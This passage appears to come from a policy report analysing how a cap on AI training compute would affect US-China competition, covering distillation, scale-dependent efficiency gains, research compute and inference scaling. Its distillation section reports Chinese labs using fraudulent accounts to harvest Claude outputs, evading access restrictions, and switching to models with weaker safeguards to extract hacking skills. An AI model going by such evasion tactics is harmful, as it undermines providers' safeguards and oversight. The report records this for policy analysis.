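| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model has less than a fifth of R1's active parameters. It scored only 4.5 points lower than R1 on MATH, but 22 points lower on GPQA and 24 lower on AIME. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score severalfold, and for a given MATH score by orders of magnitude. Citing only the MATH result would therefore greatly overstate the general benefit of distillation.

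Epoch AI tentatively inferred from two rough indications that distillation can reduce compute needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open American model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with six times fewer tokens. Other improvements contributed, so distillation accounted for at most a sixfold saving there. OpenAI's mini models also appear to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. These savings are in data and model size respectively, and neither converts neatly into FLOP. A fourfold saving in compute, for instance, would reduce a tenfold compute gap to two and a half times.

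That saving has limits. Very small models can't absorb everything a large one knows, and Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use, which is one possible reason for V4-Pro's weaker scores on CAISI's held-out tests. A lab that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks still needs to run large-scale reinforcement learning. The leading companies can also withhold their best models.

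Distillation takes so little training compute that a cap would hardly restrict it. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, Anthropic's model, if each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens. Training a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters on that much text would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of V4-Pro's pre-training compute. Most of the compute behind those tokens went into training Claude and generating its answers, and a cap on the FLOP in a Chinese lab's own training run would not count it.

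### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek just over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

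DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are few for a company of its reputation. At 10,000 tokens each, they come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen. Some could have been disproportionately useful, because DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Even so, they can hardly account for most of DeepSeek's efficiency.

OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

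The reported volumes then grew enormously. In June, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported a new accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had named seven Chinese labs and given totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
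| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

On an average day in that July fortnight, DeepSeek generated almost six times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in total in February. Not all of these exchanges produced training data. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot returned Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure. Exchange counts therefore show heavy reliance on Claude, but they can't be used to calculate how much compute was saved.

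Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't inspect the account data behind its attributions. The American government has endorsed the general charge. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models and described distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

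Their account of DeepSeek has a serious problem with dates. It lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but all four came out after R1's release in January 2025. Some could have contributed to later updates that kept the same names, but none can explain the results that started the argument about Chinese efficiency. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, did come out early enough.

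The Chinese government rejected the charges. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the American reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. The commerce ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. Neither reply addressed the specific campaigns. Fortune (2026) placed Anthropic's accusation in a wider debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. That line matters legally, but distilled data has the same effect on a compute cap whether or not the lab had permission to collect it.

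### What happened when access tightened

If Chinese labs depend on distillation, blocking it should slow them down, and American companies spent much of 2026 trying to do so. Anthropic built software to detect distillation, banned networks of accounts and began asking suspicious users to verify their identity. It also made Claude summarise its internal reasoning, since a summary is less useful for training than the full text. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

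The best evidence of an effect on Chinese development came in late November, when the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model. But that person had no obvious reason to flatter American companies, and a delay is what one would expect if Z.ai had been relying on their models.

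An American rule that took effect in the same month, on 19 November, restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres and could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This is the largest delay it expects, and distillation doesn't remove its need for chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the restrictions on chips and on model outputs as a combined threat.

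A developer that loses access to one model's outputs can still distill from others. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot found other teacher models after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access. Safeguards may therefore reduce the quality of the available teacher models more than they reduce the amount of distillation.

In the meantime, Z.ai brought out GLM-5.4, which it developed from an earlier 750-billion-parameter model. The company credits a new design with making GLM-5.4 as capable as models of 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If so, some of Z.ai's progress comes from its own engineering, although CAISI had found that the company ranked an earlier model too highly.

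### Chinese methods in American hands

American labs can borrow from China much more easily. DeepSeek has published its models' designs and released their parameters, so a competitor can study latent attention or GRPO without fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI notes that the largest AI companies still follow the academic literature, and that compute-rich labs can copy compute-poor ones most easily when the compute-poor labs' models are open. The commerce ministry says that some American companies have disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models, though Xinhua's report doesn't name the companies. Epoch has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained its models on data from DeepSeek's, but offers no evidence.

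It is hard to tell how much American labs have gained from Chinese research, because the leading companies reveal so little about their training. American labs mostly get published methods from China, and they can build on these and apply them to larger training runs. Chinese labs, by contrast, get a great deal of American model output, which helps them approach capabilities that already exist.

If a Chinese lab publishes a method that doubles efficiency, r might rise to 2 until American labs adopt it. After that, both sides are twice as efficient and r is back at 1. The advantage from a published method therefore lasts only until rivals have tested it and trained with it.

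A cap could make Chinese labs less open. When two sides have equal compute, a method that only one of them knows can put it ahead, so the labs would have more reason to keep their best methods secret. Some are already less open with their models. Epoch AI noted signs that Alibaba, which had kept its best models closed since mid-2024, was moving further towards closed releases.

### Borrowed efficiency under a cap

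Under a cap, learning from American outputs can bring China close to the American frontier but can't easily take it further. Suppose benchmark scores and training FLOP imply an r of 1.5, but learning from American outputs accounts for a factor of 2. Chinese labs' own methods would then give an r of only 0.75. With 1 unit of compute on each side, they could approach the American level easily, but to pass it they would have to rely on their own, less efficient methods. The relevant figure for who leads under a cap is therefore 0.75. Comparisons that can't separate the two sources of efficiency will tend to overstate the danger of China taking the lead.

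If American labs slowed down under a cap, Chinese labs would at first narrow the gap, because they would still be months behind and could learn from existing models. As they approached the frontier, the lack of stronger models to learn from would begin to slow them.

The opportunity for distillation also depends on the form of the cap. Under the AI Futures Project's scheme, American companies would still use most of their compute to serve outside customers, so their models would stay widely available. Without good safeguards, the data for distilling those models would stay available too. A company could close off that source by keeping its strongest model internal, but it would lose the revenue from customers.

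Home-grown efficiency gains would persist through an American slowdown. V3's low training FLOP is mainly home-grown, because it came from the mixture-of-experts design and not from distilled data. Distilled data may have made V3 and its successors better for the compute they used, but nobody has measured by how much.

The evidence favours a mixture of borrowing and independent engineering, with borrowing especially important in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. The campaigns against Claude targeted these abilities, and companies would be unlikely to mount such campaigns for data of little value. The agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese strategy goes too far, at least for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's July 2026 traffic came after V4-Pro had matched GPT-5, and the much smaller total that Anthropic reported in February can't account for that result. Slowing the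 American frontier would probably slow Chinese labs too, after a delay of some months, but they would keep improving through their own engineering and whatever compute they could still get.

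## Experiments on whether efficiency gains depend on scale

DeepSeek would keep its own methods under a cap, but they might save less compute than they do now. A saving that grows with the size of the training run is called a scale-dependent gain. It makes efficiency depend on physical compute:

E = A(C) × C

A cap that lowers C then also lowers A. How much this matters depends on how many of the important methods are scale-dependent, which few researchers had tested by experiment before 2025.

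### Undoing a decade of improvements

Epoch AI estimated that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible. They built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped individual components for older or alternative versions. They compared how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. If the model needs three times as much compute with the old component as with the new one, the new component has a gain of 3.

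| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| A newer way of encoding word positions (rotary) | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05 |

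These gains are small, and they overlap. The researchers also trained a "Retro" Transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that it would need about 3.5 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Mixture of experts was too complicated to test at this size, so they used a twofold gain from other people's experiments. In total, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement, compared with the full 22,000-fold improvement.

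### Two methods that pay off in large runs

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

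The fitted curves show how quickly this advantage grows. Some loss, about 1.9 in these tests, is due to the unpredictability of language itself, and no model can remove it. The rest falls as compute rises:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^−0.067

To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

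The other scale-dependent change concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. An influential rule from 2020, named after its lead author, Kaplan, put most additional compute into more parameters. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow equally. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived for the difference gives these savings:

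| Compute used under the 2020 rule | Saving from the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.1 times |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2 times |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4 times |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18 times |

A developer testing the two rules at 10^18 FLOP would hardly have noticed a difference, but one who followed the old rule at 10^24 FLOP would have wasted about 94 per cent of the compute.

The researchers extended the results to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for the largest runs of 2025, and found a total gain of 21,400 times. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 846, the Chinchilla rule nearly 10, and everything else about 2.5. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to measure each one's share of the gain by its logarithm, and by that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 91 per cent.

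A single change can therefore look like years of steady algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, gives a hypothetical example in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 training sizes than at 2018 sizes. A lab that switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only scaled up its training runs would appear to have improved its algorithms tenfold by 2025.

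### How reliable the results are

The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the study for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, since the largest runs used around 10^18 FLOP and the LSTMs less than 10^17. A revised version of the study roughly halves the estimated gain up to 2023, from 6,930 to 3,360. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction puts the revised figure between 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still provide most of the gain across that range. But developers have spent years tuning large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

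The study also found that gains from the newer components it tested depended little on scale. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so the modern version's advantage grows by only about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. The strongest evidence for scale-dependent gains therefore comes from changes that developers in both countries adopted years ago.

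The study didn't test better data, which is another source of efficiency. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined a typical training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical public dataset from each year, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Measured by benchmark scores, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

The researchers suggest that gains from better data might shrink with scale, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. They did not test this in larger runs. They also argue that many model improvements matter mainly because they keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

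The best test would use full-sized models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks. To test for scale dependence, the researchers needed many families of models, each trained by one recipe at several known levels of compute, so they could check whether capability rises more steeply with compute in newer families. They had only three suitable families, all from Meta with four models each, and concluded that the data were insufficient. Capability rose least steeply in the newest of these families, Llama 3.1, which is the opposite of what we would expect if efficiency gains depended on scale. The researchers were suspicious of that result and couldn't explain it, so it isn't strong evidence against scale dependence.

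### What scale dependence adds to the cost of a cap

Suppose an American lab trains a model with 9 units of compute and a Chinese lab trains one with 1, which exaggerates the real gap between single runs. If both models are Transformers, the removable part of the American model's loss will be about 18 per cent lower than the Chinese model's. If both were LSTMs, it would be only 14 per cent lower. Extra compute reduces loss more with the more scalable method, so a cap takes more from the side that has extra compute.

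The next table shows this in units of compute. The last column compares the compute an LSTM would need to match each side's Transformer.

| Common cap on a run | US uses | China uses | Ratio of compute | Ratio of equivalent LSTM compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a cap, the American lead is 21-fold, which is nine times as much compute multiplied by about 2.3 times as much efficiency gained from the Transformer. A cap of 1 unit removes both advantages. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which progress that makes the curve steeper acts as a multiplier that grows with a developer's compute.

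The 2.3 is a guide to how much another invention like the Transformer would widen the American lead. It doesn't add to today's ninefold lead, because both countries already use Transformers. If someone found a method that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, and both countries adopted it on the same day, the American lead would rise from 9 to 21 in terms of today's compute. Under a cap of 1, both would get the same benefit and stay level. An American negotiator would therefore be right to count lost future efficiency as a disadvantage of a cap, but that loss would not put China ahead.

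China would lead only if its methods worked better than America's at the permitted scale, which is possible if the two countries use different methods. For example, if an American method were 2.4 times as efficient as its Chinese rival at 10^26 FLOP, and its advantage grew with scale as fast as the Transformer's did, the two methods would be equal at 10^25 FLOP and the Chinese one would be 2.4 times as efficient at 10^24. A cap at 10^24 would then raise r from about 0.4 to 2.4 without either country improving its methods.

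There are some reasons to take this possibility seriously. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. Under a lasting limit, they might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Labs short of compute have had more reason to look for such methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that developers differed by up to 61 times in the compute they needed for a given capability, far more than the gap in chips between the United States and China. But that is the widest difference found, and it doesn't establish how far apart the two countries' best labs are.

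By contrast, DeepSeek's most important saving, mixture of experts, probably grows with scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the estimate of a twofold gain from mixture of experts is too low. It cites one study that estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimated a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

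A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about the MIT study, used a third set of experiments to suggest an efficiency gain of about six times when a model uses one in 32 of its experts, the proportion of routed experts that V3 uses. Such a model also needs about six times as much training text per active parameter. V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, compared with 39 for Llama 3.1 405B.

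A sixfold gain would explain nearly all of the advantage over Llama that remains after allowing for V3's later date. If the gain grows with scale, a tight enough cap would reduce DeepSeek's efficiency too. But the published estimates come from runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 would probably preserve much of the gain. American labs could use the same technique at that scale.

Scale dependence also affects how long a fixed cap stays effective. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If part of that fall happened only because training runs were growing, a cap would slow it. Forethought compares the study's 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with the 155-fold gain that would have occurred if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch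 to Transformers, which can't happen again. Neither figure includes better data, though, and the experiments with public datasets found a 12-fold gain from data without any increase in compute. Developers under a cap could keep looking for improvements in data.

### How much compute past discoveries needed

A cap could also make new methods harder to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute earlier discoveries required. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the draft treaty with a 10^24 FLOP limit. The study covers 36 innovations that Meta used to train Llama 3 or DeepSeek used to train V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and, where possible, recorded the speed of the hardware.

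Barnett then simulated two kinds of cap. One limited the total FLOP available for developing an innovation, and the other limited the hardware. A FLOP cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, somewhat above 10^21 FLOP, would have blocked about half of the innovations. So would a limit of eight H100s. The catalogue also allows a count at other levels:

| Limit on experiments for one innovation | Still possible | Blocked |
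|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 | 33% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 | 19% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 | 0% |

A cap on single training runs would have blocked even fewer, because most of these papers describe several runs and the table counts their total. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of these were ways to reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so nobody had to train a full model to check them. Some of the nine needed many chips for a short time. The test of one method for dividing training among chips used hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s. A strict limit on hardware would have prevented that test, but a lab with eight chips would have had little use for the method.

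The two main scale-dependent discoveries took very different amounts of compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips, so even the tightest limit in the table would have allowed them. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10^23 FLOP, so a limit of 10^22 would have blocked them. The mistake that Chinchilla corrected had come partly from experiments that were too small. But under a limit low enough to hide the mistake, it would also have wasted less compute. At 10^21 FLOP, Chinchilla's rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of less than 2.

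Five of the 36 innovations came from DeepSeek. The experiments behind them took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, roughly a sixth of the compute used in V3's final training run. Three of the five, including latent attention and DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts, needed more than 10^23 FLOP each. DeepSeek may have been short of chips, but some of its best-known ideas were among the most compute-intensive in the catalogue. A tight limit on research compute would have hindered Chinese efficiency research as well as American.

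Barnett concluded that neither caps alone nor American export controls were likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reached a similar view of export controls by a different method, predicting that they would slow progress but not stop it. In its experiments, techniques that work even with few resources produced gains of up to 3.5-fold, although the most valuable advances depended on compute.

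The catalogue probably understates the compute that discovery took. It contains only successes, and a lab may try many ideas for each one that works. It also leaves out most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large runs. But researchers with a fixed budget could save compute by running smaller experiments and abandoning poor ideas sooner. The catalogue includes nothing that closed labs kept secret and nothing about training after the main stage, so it may be a poor guide to current research on reasoning models.

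Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount used was also rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, run on about a thousand H100s, and a limit that would have allowed every past discovery would then block about half of the new ones in this group. Part of the increase may reflect the growing supply of chips, since researchers with more compute tend to run larger experiments whether or not the idea requires them.

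### If progress follows experiment compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give experiment compute a much larger role. They borrow a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In this equation, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. The parameter β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises, and λ reflects how much additional experiments help. When experiment compute grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows at a proportional rate:

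growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If the growth of experiment compute halves, the growth of efficiency halves too. The researchers measure capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. In their model, halving the growth of all research compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. When they account for the work of human researchers as well as compute, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45 per cent. Using OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, they estimate that a slowdown even without a cap would delay AI's ability to manage month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033.

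A fixed cap would be more severe than the slowdown they studied, because E would eventually stop growing. Experiments would continue and efficiency would still rise, but ever more slowly as ideas became harder to find. More researchers could partly offset this. Using the paper's estimates for OpenAI, where staff numbers grew 1.6-fold a year, the version of the model that includes labour implies long-run efficiency gains of about 1.35-fold a year under a fixed cap, compared with the researchers' estimate of about 3.5-fold for recent years. On these figures a cap would slow algorithmic progress considerably, though AI systems that could do the research themselves would add labour much faster than hiring does.

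The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizon mostly rises in a regular way with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test the claim that matters most for a cap, that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute. That claim is an assumption of the model, and past data can't easily confirm it because compute, staff and efficiency all grew together.

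*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives some independent support for expecting a slowdown. It attributes frontier progress mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithmic improvements that all developers shared. If compute stopped growing, frontier progress would lose its largest source, even if researchers kept finding new methods at the same rate.

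The catalogue of innovations and the economic model conflict less than they appear to. Given enough time, a lab limited to 10^22 FLOP per project could have made two-thirds of the discoveries in Barnett's catalogue. If its total research budget had also been limited, it would have made them more slowly, because it could have tested fewer ideas at once. A cap on research compute would therefore probably slow the search for new methods without ending it. The size of the slowdown is unclear, because nobody has measured how many experiments fail for each one that succeeds.

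Most of the discoveries in the catalogue needed only modest compute, so a cap on single runs would do little to stop American labs from using their larger research budgets to find better methods. If they kept those methods secret, they could gradually lower r. A cap on total research compute, set at the level of a leading Chinese lab, would remove that advantage.

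## Reasoning models: capability gained by running a model longer

A cap on training or research limits what a developer can build into a model, but not how much compute the developer uses on each answer once the model is finished. The side with more chips can therefore also use them for inference scaling, which means raising a model's performance by using more compute when it runs.

### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents

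A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so the simplest way to put more compute into a problem is to have the model write more. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and may check a step or drop one approach for another. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent public example of a model that gained capability by running longer. OpenAI reported that o1's scores rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and published its method. Training R1 added little to the cost of training V3. While DeepSeek was training R1-Zero, an experimental version, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

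Compute grows faster than the length of the reasoning, because the model applies its parameters to each new token and also relates that token to all the earlier ones. In V3, these two steps take equal compute at about 5,000 tokens. A 10,000-token answer therefore takes about twice as much compute as the parameters alone would require, and a 50,000-token answer takes about six times as much as its parameters alone would require. The longer answer takes 15 times the total compute of the shorter one.

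A developer can also run the model many times on the same question and select one answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls this parallel scaling and describes it as the most common form. Selection is easy when a test can recognise a correct answer, as it often can in programming. Otherwise, the developer can take the most common answer or have another model score the candidates. OpenAI and DeepSeek both reported results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition:

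| Model | Attempts per problem | How the answer was chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1 | Only one answer | 74% |
| o1 | 64 | Most common answer | 83% |
| o1 | 1,000 | Highest score from another model | 93% |
| R1-Zero | 1 | Only one answer | 71% |
| R1-Zero | 64 | Most common answer | 87% |

For o1, 64 times as much compute bought nine points. Another 16-fold increase, together with a different way of choosing, bought ten more.

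Teams of agents apply the same idea to whole projects. One copy of a model divides up the work, other copies do the parts using tools such as a web browser or code editor, and another checks and combines the results. Compute grows with the number of agents and how long each one runs. Ten agents can search ten sets of documents at once, but they can't do much to speed up a series of steps that each depend on the one before.

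The October survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that gains from inference scaling depend on the task and on the search or checking method. Comparisons between models must also account for the compute each one used. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, used many tokens to achieve its score.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Suppose a developer can train a small model with 10^24 FLOP or a large one with 10^25. The large model solves a certain kind of task in one attempt, using 10^15 FLOP. The small model needs less compute per attempt but many more attempts, so it uses 10^16 FLOP per task. For T tasks, the totals are:

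Large model: 10^25 + 10^15 × T

Small model: 10^24 + 10^16 × T

| Number of tasks | Total FLOP, large model | Total FLOP, small model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 100 billion | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |

A developer with only a few important problems saves compute by training the small model and running it longer, while one that serves the public does better with the large model. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP, both would have to use the small model, but they could still get the large model's results by using ten times the compute per task. Running 100 billion tasks this way would take a million H100s about a month at the speed assumed for training, so a developer could compensate for the cap only if it had enough chips.

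The tenfold exchange rate is invented, and real rates vary with the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites work in which smaller models beat larger ones on difficult reasoning problems when researchers allocated the extra inference well. But *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra inference beats extra training only if the task is easy enough and the system for scoring answers is good. The advantage shrank as tasks became harder. These findings are compatible if the smaller models sometimes produced right answers to the difficult problems, because no selection method can find a right answer that a model never produces.

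*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses how to divide a fixed budget between the two:

C = N × c_N + k × c_k

Here, C is the total compute, N is the number of training examples, k is the number of attempts, and c_N and c_k are the compute used per example and per attempt. In the paper's model, which is also much simpler than a language model, better training makes repeated attempts more productive because fewer problems remain almost impossible. The best policy is to add training until this effect levels off. Training and inference are therefore partly complements, so a developer under a training cap would have a weaker model and get less from each additional attempt.

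Developers can adapt to this by changing the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. The Chinchilla rule does not account for the compute needed to run the model after training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* optimizes the training and sampling budgets together. It finds that a developer who plans to draw many answers should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so that each attempt uses less compute. A cap on the FLOP in a training run would still allow this.

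### What extra inference is worth under a cap

Under a cap on training alone, American and Chinese labs might have equally good models, but the United States could still run about nine times as many copies or spend nine times as much compute on each problem. The value of that advantage depends on the problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and a reliable test recognises success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

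1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares 50 attempts with nine times as many.

| Chance of success per attempt | With 50 attempts | With 450 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 36% |

The side with fewer chips does almost as well as its rival on the easiest problem, and the gap is largest on the middle one. In practice, attempts often fail for the same reason, so extra attempts usually help less than this formula implies.

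The compute-poor side can also concentrate its inference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that extra inference improves only the current query, but a developer can direct it to hard or valuable queries. Suppose the United States spreads its 9 units evenly over 900 projects, giving each 0.01 units. If China devoted half of its one unit to ten projects, such as designing a chip or finding flaws in a particular network, each would get 0.05 units, five times as much as an American project. The United States could match the whole effort with 0.5 of its 9 units, but only if it knew which projects mattered and was willing to take the compute from other users.

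Running a model at ordinary effort takes few chips. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model that may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a cluster of only a few. A training cap would therefore not deny either country basic use of advanced models. The American advantage would be in running many copies of a model or having it reason at great length, both of which take large clusters.

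Inference can also produce better algorithms. *The Closing Window* warns that models that can automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, which is one reason a treaty might have to monitor inference as well as training. If a cap did not restrict this research, the United States could use its spare chips to run more automated researchers and gradually lower r.

A cap on research compute could close this gap only if it counted inference done for research. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to generate answers before training can reward them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would count internal inference as capabilities compute when it helps to improve models. In the paper's example, a company reduces capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share for serving customers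 from 19 to 51 per cent, which lets it run 2.7 times as much AI for customers.

Only a limit on the total number of chips would directly reduce the American advantage in inference. The next table assumes that both countries run models on all the chips they are allowed.

| Limit | US chips | China's chips | US inference relative to China's, equal efficiency | The same, if China is twice as efficient at inference |
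|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 units in total | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 unit in total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The twofold efficiency advantage is hypothetical, but a shortage of compute has given Chinese labs reason to run models more efficiently. Chan describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which cuts the arithmetic and memory needed to process earlier tokens, and a design from Moonshot that can handle up to a million tokens. Such methods matter most for long reasoning, where processing earlier tokens takes most of the compute. But they also spread between labs. Z.ai and other Chinese labs have adopted DeepSeek's method, and American labs can read about it too.

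A limit on total chips would still allow either side to concentrate compute on a few projects. If each side had 1 unit, a government that could direct its companies' chips would have an advantage over one that could not.

### Parrack's calculation

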